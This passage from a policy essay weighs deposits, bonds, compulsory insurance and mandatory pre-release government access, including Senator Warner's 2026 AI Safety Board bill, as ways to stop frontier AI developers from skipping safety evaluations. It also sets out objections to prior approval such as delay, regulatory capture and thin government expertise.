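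**A deposit** deals with the problem of companies that can't pay. Before each release, the developer would hand over money and get it back after proving that it had run the evaluation. Since the developer has to produce the proof, skipping the test would nearly always cost it the deposit, so a deposit of a little over $600 million would remove the gain from skipping it. If the developer could forge the results with only a 25 percent chance of discovery, the deposit would have to be $2.4 billion. If the deposit earned 4 percent a year and the developer could have earned 8 percent by investing the money itself, tying up $2.4 billion for a year would cost it $96 million.

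A smaller developer could buy a bond, under which another company promises to pay if the developer breaks the rule. That company would have good reason to check the evaluation before issuing the bond. American coal companies have to guarantee the cost of restoring land before they mine it, but regulators let some of the largest back the guarantee with only their own finances. Several of those went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. A frontier developer's promise to pay from its own funds would be just as weak.

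**Compulsory insurance** would provide money for victims, but premiums alone would take away little of the six-week gain. Suppose running the evaluation and fixing what it finds would cut the chance of a disaster from one in a thousand to one in 100,000, and the policy pays up to $10 billion. The insurer's expected payout is $10 million for the untested model and $100,000 for the tested one. Even if the insurer knows about the skipped test and charges for the full difference, the developer pays only $9.9 million more and keeps the rest of its $600 million.

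Covering the whole trillion dollars would raise the difference to $990 million, which is enough to deter the breach, but no insurer could pay such a claim. The American scheme for nuclear accidents, in which reactor operators buy insurance and share one another's losses, provides about $16 billion. Compulsory insurance would therefore have to work by insurers refusing to cover untested models. If a developer couldn't lawfully release a model without cover, insurers would in effect be approving releases. The policy also shouldn't cover the developer's fines, because that would weaken the other sanctions.

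### Senator Warner's AI Safety Board bill

On 29 September 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, sought the Senate's unanimous consent for his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. A single senator can block such a request (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*), and Ted Cruz of Texas did.

According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would have an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to put safety plans in place and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

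In the invented example, the 45-day wait matters more than any fine would. If the developer can't release the model until 45 days after handing it over, a 42-day evaluation run during that time adds no delay. Skipping the evaluation then gains no time on the market, so there is no $600 million to take away. This works only if the developer has to hand over the finished model, because otherwise it could start the 45 days with an early version. The wait also doesn't restrict internal use, since the 45 days count back from release.

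A shorter mandatory wait removes less of the gain from skipping an evaluation. In July Warner introduced the Secure A.I. Development Act, which would require developers to give a model's weights to the National Security Agency (NSA) at least 21 days before release. A developer that skipped a six-week evaluation would still save three weeks, worth $300 million. The bill's fines start at $100,000 a day while the model remains available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026).

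Giving the government access to a model also doesn't necessarily let it block the release. Under the July bill, the NSA could test a model and offer guidance, but not block the release or make the developer fix anything, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. The White House's Executive Order 14409 asks for less, since companies choose whether to provide a model up to 30 days early. Roll Call's account of the September bill mentions no power to refuse a release, although enforceable standards might give the board some control over one. Senate negotiators had considered going further. A draft that Reuters described in mid-September would have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's (2026) *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

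Cruz objected that Warner's bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and said he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to address the "patchwork" of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily while competing with China. Senator Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor, asked whether companies heading for the largest stock-market flotations in history would regulate themselves if doing so hurt their share price. Cruz said he was still working on his own catastrophic-risk bill with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. But Everett and Gold (2026) reported the same day, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

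Warner said on 1 October that he would keep pushing, though he expected Congress to be away until after the election. The Senate doesn't appear to have voted on his bill by early December. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes in January, he will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). A majority may still not be enough, because ending debate on a Senate bill normally takes 60 votes.

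### Objections to prior approval

Delay is the most obvious cost, and honest developers pay it too. At the assumed value, a 45-day wait costs about $640 million for a developer that has already finished its own tests. For a developer that can run a six-week evaluation during the wait, the extra delay is three days, which costs about $43 million. A regulator should therefore accept a model as soon as training ends. Delay also hurts customers, who get useful models later.

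Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, is harder to prevent by design. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican from Kentucky, argues that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote. His argument is a reason to distrust any AI law from Congress, including one that sets sanctions. But approval carries a particular risk, because officials would deal with the same few companies every few months, and large companies can bear the cost of a slow process better than new ones. The FRONTIER Act includes a modest protection against the capture of its private verifiers. Representative Trahan's office says the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, would report every year on whether they remained independent of the AI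 industry.

Companies also worry about what an examiner might learn. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint that mandatory audits and data-sharing "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records". The worry is reasonable for weights, because each additional copy could be stolen. An agency could reduce the risk by testing the model on the developer's own computers.

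Government expertise may be the most serious difficulty. In August 2026, Senator Warner and four other Democratic senators complained that the Trump administration's oversight of frontier models was unpredictable and its standards for judging national security risk were opaque (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The senators are political opponents of the administration, but a developer can't prepare for a test if it doesn't know the standard. Approval also demands more of officials than punishment does, because they have to decide whether a model's evaluation results are good enough, rather than just show that the developer skipped an evaluation.

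A deadline can make a lack of expertise more harmful. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before the US drug regulator's review deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later, although the agency disputed some of the data. An AI board with 45 days and too few testers would face the same pressure. The board's delays would put the public at risk if the law let a developer release its model automatically on day 45, or cost the developer $100 million a week if it had to wait for an answer.
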